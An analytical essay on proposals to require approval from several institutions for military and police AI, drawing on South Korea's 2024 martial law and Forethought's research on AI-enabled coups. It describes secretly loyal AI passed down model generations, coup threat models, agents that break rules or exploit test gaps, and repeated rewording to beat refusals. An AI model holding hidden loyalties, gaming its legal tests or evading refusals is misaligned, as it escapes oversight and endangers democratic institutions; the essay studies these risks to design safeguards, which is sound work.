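# Proposals to require multi-institution approval for military and police AI systems

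## Why would military and police AI need approval from more than one institution?

Multi-institution approval is a rule under which an AI system, or an order to one, takes effect only if bodies that do not answer to one another consent. These are usually an executive, a legislature and a court. Some researchers who study how AI could help a leader seize power want such rules for AI that does the work of soldiers and police officers, because it would replace people who can obstruct illegal plans. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order, a clerk can delay it, and an official can report it. A ruler whose AI was built simply to obey would no longer have to worry about this resistance.

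### The people a ruler needs

Even dictators depend on other people's work. This is the starting point of *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research institute on AI strategy. Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, so power is spread among many people whatever the constitution provides. The report argues that mature democracies rarely see even an attempted military coup because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

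That expectation may matter as much as the loyalty. Davidson explained why on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Hardly any soldiers want to fight fellow soldiers, so each tries to end up on the side the others will join. Coup plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. A tenth of an army can win if the rest believe the coup has already succeeded. Open refusal therefore seems to have an effect beyond the refuser's own unit, since it shows everyone else that the coup could still fail.

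### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared emergency martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, during a long quarrel with the opposition, which held a majority in the National Assembly. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so the Assembly's building became the target.

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 and described his orders in its ruling (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). He had the defence minister send troops to the Assembly. He told the Army Special Warfare Command to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before they had a quorum. He called the head of the national police six times, and the police closed off the grounds. The defence minister had a commander trace 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and several party leaders.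 Other soldiers entered the National Election Commission without a warrant and took the phones of the staff on duty.

According to the legal scholar Yoomin Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, the troops' helicopters needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, starting at 22:46, because he got no clear answer about their purpose. The helicopters arrived at 23:40, which Won estimates was some 40 minutes late. Soldiers broke second-floor windows and got in at around 00:45, according to ICONnect, the blog of the *International Journal of Constitutional Law*. At 1:01, all 190 lawmakers present, out of 300, voted to lift martial law.

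If the helicopters had come on time and everything else had followed at the same pace, the soldiers would have been inside by about five past midnight, nearly an hour before the vote instead of a quarter of an hour. This estimate is rough, but the effects of the other refusals that night are harder to quantify.

Military lawyers resisted too. Won reports that Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six colleagues in the Defense Counterintelligence Command objected to seizing the election commission's servers. Other corps sent troops, but Won reports that the Army's 1st Corps sent none after its legal director called the order illegal.

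The record is less clear for the better-known refusers. Kwak Jong-keun, who led the special forces, said three days later that he had judged the order to drag out lawmakers clearly illegal and had defied it (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). According to The Korea Times (2024), he halted the entry when field commanders told him, "We cannot proceed", which could mean either that they were physically blocked or that they objected to the order. One of his brigade commanders later testified that Kwak had phoned between 00:50 and 1:00 to pass on the president's order, along with a suggestion to cut the electricity if necessary (Asia Business Daily, *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*).

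Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became famous for telling his troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, on the way to the Assembly, and the Defence Ministry gave him a medal for it. In August 2026 a special prosecutor indicted him for taking part in the insurrection. According to the prosecutor's timeline, reported in the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's *서강대교 넘지 말라*, Cho told a unit at the bridge at about 1:04, just after the vote, that everyone in the Assembly had to be dragged out. He did not tell the unit to wait until about 20 minutes later. An earlier special prosecutor had reviewed the same conduct but declined to charge him, giving more weight to the final order. Cho's lawyers say he thought the operation was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and kept his instructions passive on purpose, according to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.

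The head of the national police, Cho Ji-ho, sent hundreds of officers to the Assembly, and the Constitutional Court removed him from his post for it (Associated Press, *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*, 2025). But he testified at a hearing that he had decided, without telling anyone, to ignore the order to arrest lawmakers (Financial News, 2025). A criminal court sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

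### What the refusals did, and what the vote did

Refusal and delay gained time and prevented bloodshed, but they did not end martial law. The Constitutional Court found that the quick vote was possible only because the public resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. The public played a large part. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) describes thousands of people who blocked military vehicles and helped lawmakers over the walls. "Passively" also seems accurate for much of what the troops did, since outright refusals were less common than slow or half-hearted compliance.

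The vote provided the legal basis for ending martial law. Soldiers began to leave soon afterwards, and the cabinet formally lifted martial law at 4:30. The vote also gave every hesitant officer the same public signal at the same moment, and Singh's theory holds that such a signal is what sways an army. If the second prosecutor is right, Colonel Cho is an example, because he changed his orders only after the vote.

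A vote can still fail to end martial law. In 1952 a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's resolution against it, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. In 2024 Yoon claimed to have ordered a withdrawal as soon as the resolution passed, but Kwak testified that no such order reached him and that he withdrew his troops on his own judgment (Asia Business Daily's *Gwak Jong-geun Challenges Yoon Following Hong Jang-won* reports both accounts). The 2024 resolution took effect because armed people accepted it. Lawmakers were able to vote only because soldiers moved slowly, but that slowness would not have ended martial law without the vote.

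If obedient machines replaced those soldiers, both halves of the defence would weaken together. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the South Korean commanders for this reason and warns that, as AI replaces people in government, nobody will be left to refuse or "slow-roll" an unlawful order. Some of the people who helped most that night had desk jobs in airspace control and legal offices. Software could probably take over work like theirs well before robots can storm a parliament, so the check could start to weaken earlier than the more dramatic scenarios suggest.

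Human refusal is also an imperfect safeguard, because leaders can screen out people who are likely to refuse. According to Financial News (2026), prosecutors allege that the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command kept generals who opposed martial law from being promoted. If so, the screening took months, left documents behind and still missed many people. Changing the instructions of a robot force might take far less time and reach every robot.

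### Coups and loyalties

In an *AI-enabled coup*, one person or a small group seizes power by using advanced AI to replace or overpower the people whose cooperation they would once have needed. For example, a small group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take control of the army's armed robots and turn them on the government.

An AI system has *singular loyalty* if it is built to obey one person or a small group, even against the law. Forethought describes a scenario where an army hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first, so some of the robots would carry out an illegal order from the head of state. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. Davidson also said on the AXRP podcast that current US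 law might allow the government to program such robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief.

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden allegiance trained into an AI system and designed to pass inspection. The head of an AI company might tell the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models loyal to him personally. Those models could then do the same to their successors, until an army deploys robots that have passed every security test but are still loyal to him.

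Approval rules most directly address singular loyalty, because a legislature or court can read the rules an openly obedient system follows and refuse consent. Secret loyalties also call for technical audits, because neither institution can object to a loyalty it cannot see.

### Human control, internal approval and multi-institution approval

Much of the public argument about military AI concerns human control of weapons, meaning that a person decides, or at least supervises, whether a weapon fires. Human control guards against machine error and attacks on the wrong people, but it does not determine whom that person obeys. A thousand drones run by one operator are under human control, yet someone planning a coup may need only that operator's loyalty to use them.

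Internal approval means that several officials sign off, all of whom answer to the same head of government. That can catch mistakes and stop a rogue subordinate, but it is weak against the person at the top, who can pressure the signatories, dismiss them or ignore them. South Korean law required the cabinet to deliberate before any declaration of martial law. Yoon called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly beforehand, and several have testified that he informed them of a decision he had already made. The Constitutional Court found that the prime minister and the relevant ministers had not countersigned the proclamation. He went ahead anyway. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence, partly for violating the ministers' right to deliberate, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). That came 19 months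 too late to stop anything on the night. (A life sentence for insurrection is under appeal.)

If military and police AI needs approval from more than one institution, at least some of that approval must come from people whom the head of government does not command. Their independence in practice varies by country, and a party that controls both the executive and the legislature can make the two act much like one institution.

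An approval requirement also differs from a veto, because the decision can't take effect until approval is given, rather than going ahead unless someone stops it. The National Assembly had something close to a veto in 2024. Martial law applied from the moment Yoon declared it, and lawmakers had to get past a police cordon and assemble a quorum to end it. If the constitution had required their approval beforehand, Yoon would have gained nothing by keeping them out of the chamber, because martial law would not have been lawful without their vote. The drawback of such a rule is that a legislature scattered by a real invasion could not approve martial law either.

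### Military AI now, and the AI these proposals have in mind

Armed forces already use general-purpose AI, mostly to help people who remain in charge. The US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro and to help with targeting in the fighting with Iran. Forethought mentions both cases in its post on government deployment. It adds that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that the government could rescind it at any time. No specific rules govern the military's use of general-purpose models.

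The coup scenarios assume much more capable AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's 2025 report describes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace human soldiers completely. They say this is far beyond present systems. They also report broad disagreement about whether and when such AI will arrive, though many researchers and industry leaders thought five or ten years was plausible at the time. A coup would not require a fully automated army. In Davidson's example, 10% of the machines in a force are loyal to the plotter, and the other 90% do nothing because a constitutional crisis makes it unclear what they should do.

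Machines would not necessarily be worse than people at refusing illegal orders. Developers could train them to follow the law whoever gives the order, and Forethought expects real pressure to do so. Such a machine might have refused more promptly than Colonel Cho did that December night. But someone has to write its rules and decide what happens when a president and a parliament disagree about what is legal. If whoever does this answers only to the president, the president could still control which orders the machine refuses.

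### Three tests for a proposal

Agreeing that no single person should command a robot army is much easier than writing a rule to prevent it. The 2025 report expresses "significant uncertainty" about which specific rules would work best. Three tests help identify usable proposals.

A concrete proposal names the institutions that must consent, specifies which decision needs their consent (buying a system, releasing it for a mission, giving it a single order, or changing its rules), and states what the system does if they never consent.

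Feasibility depends partly on engineering, because the approval requirement has to be built into the AI system as well as written into the rules. It also depends on whether a country's constitution permits the arrangement and whether its forces could still fight under it.

The last test is how widely people endorse this specific proposal. A government can call for human control of weapons without agreeing to let a court or legislature delay their use.

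## What do researchers on AI-enabled coups recommend?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the fullest recommendations in a 2025 Forethought report. They argue that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and they propose two ways to divide control, along with rules on off-switches, suppliers and weapons research. As written, neither way of dividing control requires consent from outside the executive. The only roles for other branches of government are a possible court veto and legislative oversight of weapons research.

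### Where the rules would go

A rule against misusing AI can be set out in anything from a company's internal policy to a statute. Company policies are easier to adopt than laws, but also easier to drop. The report considers model specifications and government purchasing contracts especially promising places for such rules. A model specification states how an AI model should behave and guides its training. A purchasing contract can restrict what officials do with the system, and the government can't rewrite it alone.

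For armed robots, the specification would require them to follow the law and refuse illegal orders. The proposal also includes, "more speculatively", a ban on fully autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Many independent teams would test the robots in a very wide range of scenarios before any army deployed them. Reviewing logs afterwards works when a wrongdoer needs many harmful answers from a model, but one bad response from a military system might cause a catastrophe. Forethought therefore advised in 2025 that AI should stay out of the military until it was far more robust, though armed forces are already using it.

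Limits on command would still matter if this training failed and the robots accepted an illegal order.

### Two ways to divide control

The first design keeps the existing chain of command. Lower-level officers each control a small group of autonomous weapons, so a general who wants to use a large force has to give orders through them. Even if the weapons obey every order, the officers can refuse to pass one on.

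The second design lets a large group of weapons act as one coordinated force, but orders to it take effect only after several people approve them. Bigger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Forethought gives no numbers, but as an illustration, shifting a patrol route might take two approvals, while moving the whole force from the border to the capital might take six. Someone would have to decide which orders count as big changes, and a plotter could try to pass off one big change as several small ones.

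Under the first design, an officer who refuses withholds only his own group, and each accomplice a plotter recruits brings only a share of the force. Under the second, if every approver must agree, one refusal stops the whole force, but a plotter who wins over all the approvers gets the whole force at once.

The report describes the approvers as "multiple high-ranking officials". If they all answer to the president, the second design is a form of internal approval, with the weaknesses that Yoon's cabinet showed in 2024. The court would be independent but would have only a veto. The report doesn't specify who would bring an order to the court or whether the weapons would have to wait for a ruling. Robots might reach a parliament much faster than the soldiers in Seoul did, so a veto would probably be useful only if the order were on hold until the court ruled.

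### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs 2,000 armed robots and no officer controls more than 500. At least four officers must then cooperate. In general, the minimum number of officers is the force a coup needs divided by the largest force any one officer controls, rounded up.

A general might command ten such officers, who together control 5,000 robots. If each officer independently has a one-in-five chance of joining a coup, the chance that at least four join is about 12%. A general who could command the robots directly would not need any of the officers to join.

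The protection shrinks quickly if the general can replace officers who refuse and then ask their replacements. If he can ask a total of 20 candidates, his chance of finding four willing ones rises to about 59%. With 40 candidates, it is about 97%. The rule is still formally met, because no officer controls more than 500 robots and four of them must cooperate, but the general has picked those four.

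The calculation leaves out the time it would take to replace officers and the possibility that each dismissed officer could warn others. It also treats the officers' decisions as independent, although soldiers in a coup watch one another closely. Still, the first design seems to depend heavily on who can appoint and remove the officers.

In a footnote on the danger of concentrating a country's AI development in a single project, Forethought suggests that the legislature could have to approve appointments to the project's top posts, removals from them, and especially high-stakes decisions. The same rule for officers who command robots would stop the general from replacing them on his own. Forethought doesn't propose this, and a legislature could hardly vet every junior officer, though it might manage to approve dismissals during an emergency.

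The limit of 500 also depends on how many robots a coup needs, which nobody knows. The report cites coups in which 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon, 60 deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. If 150 robots were enough, one officer with 500 could act alone. Requiring four accomplices would mean giving each officer fewer than 50 robots, and an army of 100,000 robots would then need more than 2,000 officers. Such a low limit would give up some of the savings that make robots attractive.

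In the original example, the six officers who refuse still control 3,000 robots, more than the plotters have. Those robots would help only if their officers were willing and authorized to use them.

### Off-switches and multiple suppliers

Dividing command does little against robots with a secret loyalty, because they would ignore the chain of command during a coup. Forethought proposes two safeguards against secret loyalties.

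One recommendation is to give robots a remote off-switch under human control. The switch would be hard-coded, so it would work even if the robot's neural network responded incorrectly in an unfamiliar situation. It would also stop a secretly loyal robot that disobeyed an instruction to stop, because a circuit would cut the robot's power.

The report doesn't specify who would hold the off-switch, which a plotter could also use. It notes elsewhere that a head of state who controlled military AI might be able to keep other forces from intervening, even if he couldn't use those forces himself. A president with sole control of the off-switches could disable units loyal to the constitution while a small human guard seized parliament. If several institutions each had a switch, any one of them could stop a coup or disarm the country in wartime, and hackers would have more targets.

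The other safeguard, "balance of production", means buying from enough suppliers that no single supplier's robots could carry out a coup. In the example above, each supplier would have to provide fewer than 2,000 of the 5,000 robots, so the army would need at least three suppliers. The report also recommends that the underlying AI come from several companies. Otherwise, defence contractors might all use the same company's AI to design and pilot their machines, and a secret loyalty in that AI could spread to every robot. This would be difficult if one AI company were far ahead, because contractors might have to use its models to stay competitive.

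In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson described a tighter arrangement in which two companies' AI systems could share each robot, with one controlling it and the other able to shut it down. If one company's system had a secret loyalty, there would be no strong reason to expect the other's to have the same one. Davidson thinks even two companies would provide much of the protection, since each company's AI could also audit the other's. The arrangement would guard against a corrupt supplier, but a president could still give both systems the same unlawful order.

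### Oversight of weapons research

A plotter may not need the army's robots. The report warns that advanced AI could design and build weapons fast enough, and with few enough human workers, for someone to assemble a private force in secret. It therefore recommends government supervision of any research by private AI companies on weapons that could enable a coup. It also recommends that both the legislature and the executive oversee the government's own projects, which should ideally involve enough people for whistleblowers to notice a plot.

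Companies and outside auditors would test whether AI was becoming dangerously good at military research. The researchers expect AI to become good at AI research first, so they suggest watching that ability as an early warning. Factories would come under even closer oversight, based on what they could produce. This would include a plant that makes delivery drones if its owner could quickly and discreetly switch it to making armed ones.

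The United States government already has some of the powers needed to oversee weapons research. Forethought says the executive could demand information under the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over industry for national defence. Congress could use subpoenas, regulation or conditions on funding. This makes such oversight easier to start than a new approval system for military orders. However, the oversight described in the report does not clearly include a power to refuse approval. A committee could learn about a weapons programme and be unable to stop it without passing a law or cutting its funding.

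### What the authors leave open

The report calls its two designs "possible directions" and its rules preliminary. It says many of the rules will probably be hard to design and put into practice. Overly cautious rules could also slow useful work, which would make them harder to introduce and give a power-seeking leader an excuse to remove them. The report acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many safeguards anyway, but argues that the safeguards would still lower the risk.

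Davidson told AXRP that the recommendations were "on a very high level". Someone still has to write the exact rules and name the bodies that would share access to powerful AI. The command designs also don't specify how many people must approve an order, who those people are, or who can dismiss them.

The legal basis is also unsettled. Davidson listed two questions for research: who has legal authority over buying automated military systems, and who would by default have a say in their loyalties. Until someone answers these for a particular country, it is hard to tell whether either design needs a new statute, a change to military regulations or just a contract clause. One step he suggested is drafting model contracts between governments and AI companies.

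### What Forethought's 2026 policy agenda adds

Forethought's 2026 agenda, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, turns to what Congress could do. It asks for more work on rules that would make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opposition, and gives four examples:

- technical guardrails against abuse
- a limit on how much autonomous force any one human can command
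- multi-party authorization, in which several people must approve an action
- geofencing, which uses software to restrict where a weapon can operate

The agenda lists these ideas without developing them. The 2025 report presented split command and joint approval as alternatives, but a law could combine them. For example, it could let one officer direct up to 500 robots alone and require other people's approval for any larger operation.

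The agenda's more detailed oversight proposals would require agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use and treat those logs as federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to outside bodies, ideally something like a congressional committee or the FISA courts, which secretly review requests for foreign intelligence surveillance. Whistleblowers in national security agencies would be allowed to talk to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would get more capacity to examine military and intelligence AI.

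These measures would involve institutions outside the president's control, which the two command designs mostly don't do. But those institutions would only receive information and couldn't withhold consent. An automatic alert might reach a committee early enough to be useful, though the agenda doesn't specify whether the committee could then halt the system.

Forethought sees a practical opportunity in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Adding a provision to it is easier than passing a separate law, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has already drawn lawmakers' attention to autonomous weapons.

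The agenda acknowledges that some of its rules could slow the adoption of AI, and that a democracy has to survive foreign competition. It therefore favours safeguards that don't significantly weaken military capability. By that standard, a limit on the number of robots each officer controls, or an automatic log, would probably be easier to defend than court approval for every order.

### Do other researchers recommend the same things?

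Other researchers share the worry, but it is less clear that they support the same remedies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that insiders, hackers or political leaders could take control of an automated military, and refers readers to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for more. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of the AI that companies use internally, also warns of AI-enabled coups. These warnings support taking some action, but they do not endorse either command design.

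Arms-control proposals tend to focus on keeping humans in charge. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that competition will push armies to replace people with faster and possibly cheaper machines. It suggests that countries might each insist that their adversaries keep humans in control. It also asks whether military AI can leave room for the kind of human disobedience that helped prevent nuclear war. Forethought's first design would leave some room, because human officers would stand between a general and the robots.

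*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a much more exact rule. It asks Congress to guarantee a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and defensive systems that must react quickly would be exempt. The rule is meant to keep operators from approving attacks automatically, and Congress could enact it nearly as written. But it would do little against a coup, because an operator loyal to the coup's leaders could use the five seconds to approve an unlawful attack.

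*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) partly conflicts with Forethought's recommendations. It warns that armed forces that depend on outside companies' models may let those companies set limits on military operations. It proposes treating each model as a replaceable part of a system that the state owns, with the state holding final authority. Replaceable models would make it easier to use several suppliers, as Forethought recommends. But Forethought also recommends contracts that let companies as well as governments veto especially dangerous projects or deployments, which is hard to reconcile with the state having final authority. The two positions might be compatible if "the state" meant several branches of government, but if it meant the defence ministry alone, removing the company's veto would also remove a check on a coup.

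Anti-coup measures may also conflict with efforts to stop AI systems from seizing power for themselves. A commenter on Forethought's LessWrong summary argued that anyone who considers a human takeover only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover should check how each anti-coup measure affects the risk of an AI takeover. The effects will vary. Audits for secret loyalties could reduce both risks, since they might also uncover goals that nobody intended the AI to have. An off-switch would probably reduce both too.

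### How concrete is each recommendation?

In the table, "high" means a lawmaker could draft the rule with few further decisions. "Medium" means the mechanism is clear but an essential choice is missing, and "low" means the source gives little more than an aim or a type of safeguard.

| Recommendation | Source | What is specified | What is missing | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate officers for separate groups of weapons | Forethought, 2025 | Senior officers must go through subordinates | Size of each group; who can replace the officers | Medium |
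| Several approvers for a large group | Forethought, 2025 | Orders take effect only after approval | Number and independence of approvers | Medium |
| Court veto | Forethought, 2025 | A court could stop unlawful orders | Which court; who asks it; whether orders wait | Low |
| Off-switch | Forethought, 2025 | Remote, hard-coded and under human control | Who holds it | Medium |
| Multiple suppliers | Forethought, 2025 | No supplier's systems could carry out a coup | The largest safe share | Medium |
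| Oversight of weapons research | Forethought, 2025 | Legislature and executive both take part | When it starts; any power to refuse | Low |
| Legislative approval of top posts in a single national AI project | Forethought, 2025 | Covers appointments and removals | Which posts | Medium |
| Limit on the force one person commands | Forethought, 2026 | The limit applies to each human | The limit itself | Low |
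| Multi-party authorization | Forethought, 2026 | More than one party must approve | Which parties; which actions | Low |
| Geofencing | Forethought, 2026 | Location restricts use | Which areas; who can change them | Low |
| Logs and automatic alerts | Forethought, 2026 | Logs become federal records; courts or committees get alerts | What the recipients can do | Medium |
| Five-second decision window | ARI | Minimum time, waivers and exemptions | Any division of command | High, but for human control only |

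## Is it enough to build AI forces that obey the law?

A president planning a coup would gain little from replacing soldiers with robots if every robot refused illegal orders. Some legal scholars want governments to use only AI that refuses such orders. That would probably stop the most blatant abuses, if developers could make such AI reliable. But leaders who seize power often claim to be acting legally, so a robot would also need to recognize when that claim is false.

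### What the system must refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The paper uses "AI agents" to mean future systems that can do whatever a human expert can do at a computer, which could include hacking into networks, piloting military drones or sending orders to human soldiers.

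They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only when breaking it would cause trouble for its user. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Henchmen would be especially dangerous in government, where immunity often protects officials from legal consequences. A henchman working for a president who expected to escape punishment would have very little reason to obey the law.

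In one scenario, set in 2032, a president who is behind in key states orders a military team of AI hackers to assassinate her opponent. She may be immune from prosecution because of a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, though lawyers dispute whether the ruling goes that far. The killing would still be murder under military law, so a law-following system would refuse the order even if no court could punish her for giving it.

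Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating particular laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI has made this unnecessary, because current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language. A future agent could also keep track of changes in the law and consult a lawyer about hard cases.

The agents would have to follow only some laws. The article gives priority to the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (which covers wrongs such as injuring someone), and leaves the exact list to later research. Constitutional law probably matters most for preventing coups, but its wording is often the vaguest.

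*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that anyone who wants to deploy an AI agent in a high-stakes government role should first have to show that it follows the law, even when instructed not to. The strength of this safeguard depends largely on who judges the evidence. If a defence ministry certified its own robots, the approval would be only internal.

The idea is still at an early stage. More than forty scholars met to discuss it in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the discussions without claiming a consensus.

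### How this compares with a soldier's duty

Military law generally expects soldiers to treat orders as lawful unless they are manifestly unlawful, meaning anyone could see they were illegal. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, following orders is no defence to a war crime if the order was manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, points out that American soldiers have strong reasons to resist abuses because they have their own obligation to uphold the Constitution and lack many of the president's legal protections.

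The word "manifestly" leaves soldiers with little protection if they refuse a doubtful order and turn out to be wrong. That makes some sense for people who have no legal training and may have seconds to decide. An AI system could check the relevant law almost at once, so its designers could expect it to refuse more orders than a soldier must. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how certain it should be, and accept that it might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal.

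One way to set the threshold for refusing an order is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the system's estimate of the probability that an order is illegal, *L* the harm from carrying out an illegal order, and *M* the harm from refusing a legal one. Refusing is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*M*, which is equivalent to *p* > *M*/(*L* + *M*). If wrongly clearing a parliament is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing to clear it, the system should refuse once *p* passes 10%. For a missile-defence system, wrongly refusing to fire might be nine times as bad as wrongly firing, and then the system should obey until *p* passes 90%. Somebody has to choose the values of *L* and *M*, and a president who chose them could make a "law-following" force obey almost any order.

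People also resist orders for different reasons, a strength that identical machines lack. In Seoul, Colonel Kim held up the helicopters because nobody gave him a clear answer about their purpose, not because he had judged the flight illegal. A system that refused only illegal orders might have let them through. And if one model ran the whole force, every unit could act on the same mistaken legal judgment.

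The risk of prison can also deter soldiers from obeying criminal orders, but it can't deter a robot. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) stress in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that states and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and can't outsource that duty to technology. This principle is sound for ordinary military operations, but it offers little protection when the commander is planning a coup.

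### Do current models refuse?

In simulated wars, language models have chosen targets that the law of war protects. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated international crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 made military decisions. All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, and the average casualty score rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These models are old, and Drinkall used the ordinary public versions, so the results are weak evidence of how a system adapted for military use today would behave.

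Some of the law of war may be very hard to build into a machine. Commanders, for example, must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Assaad and Dorsey write that developers rarely build safeguards for this judgment into their systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible.

Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing how models respond to attempts to seize power in *PowerBench*. They sent 576 requests for help with shifting power, along with 192 control requests, to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The control requests shifted nobody's power, but models might refuse them for other reasons.

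| What the user wanted | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else (all cases) | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a society | 41.3% |
| Something that shifts no power (control) | 20.3% |

Even when a whole society stood to lose power, the models gave at least some help with most requests. Their average refusal rates across all requests ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%, so an army's choice of model could matter a great deal.

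This falls short of a test of unlawful orders, because the requests never specified how the user would take power, many of the goals could be legal, and some requests concerned fiction. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning and sent each request only once, as a single message. A model that had time to reason, or clear evidence of a crime, might refuse more often. But a user who kept trying might get past many of the refusals. If each rewording had an independent one-in-ten chance of working, a user who tried seven would have a better than even chance of success.

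They also found that the odds of a model refusing to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. In automated forces, where orders might pass through several AI systems, such refusals might slow a plot but might also block legitimate orders.

Models can also break rules to save money. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol had twelve models act as purchasing agents for companies. The models' standing instructions included an environmental regulation on large purchases, but certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. Including the rule was not enough to make the agents comply. Stating a penalty could even backfire, because the agents then treated the legal duty as a calculation, as an AI henchman would, and the calculation favoured breaking the rule. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026)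 likewise reports that agents tend to put finishing a task ahead of legal limits.

AI systems that defer too readily to rules would also help a usurper. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. After a coup, such a model might refuse to help citizens get around the new regime's decrees.

Better test scores might not show that an AI will obey the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats it as an open question whether researchers can build AI that regards the law as a duty, rather than AI that merely behaves lawfully. It adds that AI agents often find shortcuts that satisfy a measure without achieving its purpose. A robot could pass all its developers' legal tests and still exploit a gap the tests didn't cover.

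### An order to clear parliament

Suppose developers solved these problems and every robot reliably followed its own interpretation of the law. A president declares an emergency and orders AI units to clear the parliament building. The constitution lets the president use the army to protect public buildings in an emergency. It also lets parliament end an emergency by majority vote, but it doesn't specify whether troops may empty the chamber. The president's lawyers argue that the order is lawful because the members are in danger and can vote later, and no court has ruled on the question.

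This order is harder to judge than an order to shoot the members would be. Forethought's 2025 report discusses three ways an AI system could settle such a case, and any of them could end with the robots clearing the building.

**The drafter's intent.** Developers could train the system to infer what the author of a rule meant. If the author is whoever wrote the constitution, the robots would probably refuse to lock members out of parliament, because there would be little point in letting parliament vote on an emergency if the president could keep its members out. But the robots would also follow a model specification, and an official in the president's defence ministry might have written the part about emergencies. If that official privately meant "protect" to include "empty", the robots would act on a meaning that nobody else could find in the text. Forethought thinks this method would give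 authors far too much power.

**A committee's predicted judgment.** The system could instead predict how an appointed committee would rule. For questions of law, the obvious committee is a court. This approach suits an emergency because the robots wouldn't have to wait for a hearing. If they predicted that the constitutional court would reject the order, they would stay outside.

If the president had already filled the court with loyal judges, however, the robots would correctly predict a favourable ruling and clear the building. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that disputes over many of the rules that bind the executive never reach a court, which leaves the system little to base a prediction on. They would forbid the system from counting on bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon, since neither makes an act legal.

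The president might also claim to be the right authority on what the law means. In the United States, presidents can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, though they usually leave this to the Justice Department. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law requiring AI to reject some of those interpretations would intrude on the president's authority, but they don't answer the question. If the robots had to accept the executive's interpretation, the president's lawyers could decide in advance that an order was legal.

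An honest and independent court would create a different danger, because the judges could stage a coup themselves. If they baselessly claimed the powers of parliament and the government, human soldiers would probably ignore them, but robots trained to defer completely to the court would obey. Forethought suggests training AI to predict what the committee would decide if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith, but admits that this is harder to define.

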